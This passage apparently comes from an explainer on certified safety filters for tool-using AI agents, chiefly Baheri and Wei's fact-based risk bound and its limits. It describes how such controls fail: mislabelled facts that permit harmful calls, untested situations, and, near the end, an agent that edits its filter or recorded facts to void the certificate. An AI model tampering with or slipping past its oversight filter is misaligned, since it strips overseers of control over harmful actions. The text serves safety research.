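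| The environment responds in the same way to every agent | A website treats some agents differently |

Baheri and Wei use the logs to test the first assumption. For each combination of current state and call, they check whether the previous state helps to predict the next state. If it does, the current state is missing a variable, like the cart's velocity in the earlier example.

With the full list of facts, none of the 15 combinations that had enough data failed the test. Without the fact that records whether the agent has confirmation, 4 of 7 failed.

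A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. The test covers only situations that appear in the logs, and it can miss the effects of events many steps earlier. Looking further back spreads the data over more cases. When Baheri and Wei used the previous call as well as the previous state, the number of failures with the fact missing fell from 4 to 2. They conclude that the test "can refute a predicate set, never certify one". An analyst who adds a fact after a failed test needs fresh logs for the certificate.

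Even a small violation can add a lot to the risk. If the probabilities of the next state can differ by up to η in total between histories with the same facts, the certified risk over T calls rises by at most Tη/2. In the file system, T was 10 and the largest measured difference was 0.08, which could add 0.4 to a risk budget of 0.05. Differences that large also arise by chance, so this one is not evidence of a violation. But the analyst would have to know that η is below 0.01 to keep the possible addition below 0.05, and that cannot be established from these logs.

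### Learned and hand-chosen states

An engineer can easily check whether a hand-chosen list of facts includes confirmation, test what happens without it, and explain why the filter blocked a call. The list may also remain valid when the company changes the model. A learned state can capture patterns that nobody thought to list, but it is hard to tell what it leaves out, and a network trained on one model's activations will not necessarily work on another's.

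| Method | State | What counts as failure | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRT-Align | Activations at one layer | A classifier's judgement of offensiveness | None |
| BarrierSteer | Activations | Learned from labelled replies | Only if the learned boundary and the model of the activations are right |
| ReGuard | A learned summary of text | An outcome in a simulator, such as a collision | None |
| Baheri and Wei | Yes-or-no facts | Irreversible harm that the analyst has listed | A bound on risk if the assumptions hold |

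The main problem with lists of facts is that each added fact doubles the number of states. Four facts give 16 states, and 20 give about a million. With six types of call, 20 facts give more than six million combinations of state and call, and each one the agent might use needs its own data. A short list may leave out something important, but a long one may leave most combinations without enough data, and the filter then blocks them whenever harm is among the possible results.

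Some facts are also hard to read from the environment. A program can look up whether a file is protected, but deciding whether an email shares confidential information requires interpretation. *MENTOR* (2026) uses a language model to turn the task description and tool outputs into such facts, and fixed rules then determine which calls to block. The rules are as easy to inspect as before, but their results now depend on the language model's output. If the model wrongly labels an action as confirmed by the user, the rules can permit a harmful call.

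### From small models to frontier agents

The language models in the file-system test had at most 7 billion parameters, and the largest one tested with BRT-Align had about 20 billion. These results cannot show how often a frontier agent would cause harm without a filter, or how useful it would be with one. Baheri and Wei's theorem does not depend on the model's size, because it assumes the worst possible agent. If a more capable agent gets past the filter, one of the theorem's assumptions must have been wrong.

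A capable agent is more likely to expose such mistakes. It may combine tools in ways no engineer expected and produce a result missing from the list, or reach situations that never occurred in the logs, where nobody has tested whether the chosen facts are enough. The filter must also remain outside the agent's control, because an agent that can edit the filter or the recorded facts can make the certificate meaningless.

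The file system had only five types of tool call besides HALT. But many agents can write and run their own programs, so a single "run code" call could read a file, delete a database or send a message. Baheri and Wei let the analyst divide a tool into several types of call according to safety-relevant details. Finding those details can be as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will do, though. An engineer could instead limit what any program can access, for example by running it on a copy of the files.

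The guarantee gets weaker as tasks get longer. The file-system episodes ended after ten calls. For a task of 1,000 calls, η would have to be below 0.0001 to keep the possible added risk below 0.05. Other agents may also change the files between calls, so the same call in the same recorded state can have different results. The analyst could treat their actions as a disturbance, but would then need to know what those agents can do.

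Amo Alonso and Pavone add that engineers usually design a separate controller for each process. One controller may adjust the activations while another changes how the model picks tokens and a user's message changes the goal. Each correction alters the system the other controllers were designed for, so a guarantee for one controller may not hold when all of them run together. The survey lists combining them as an open problem.
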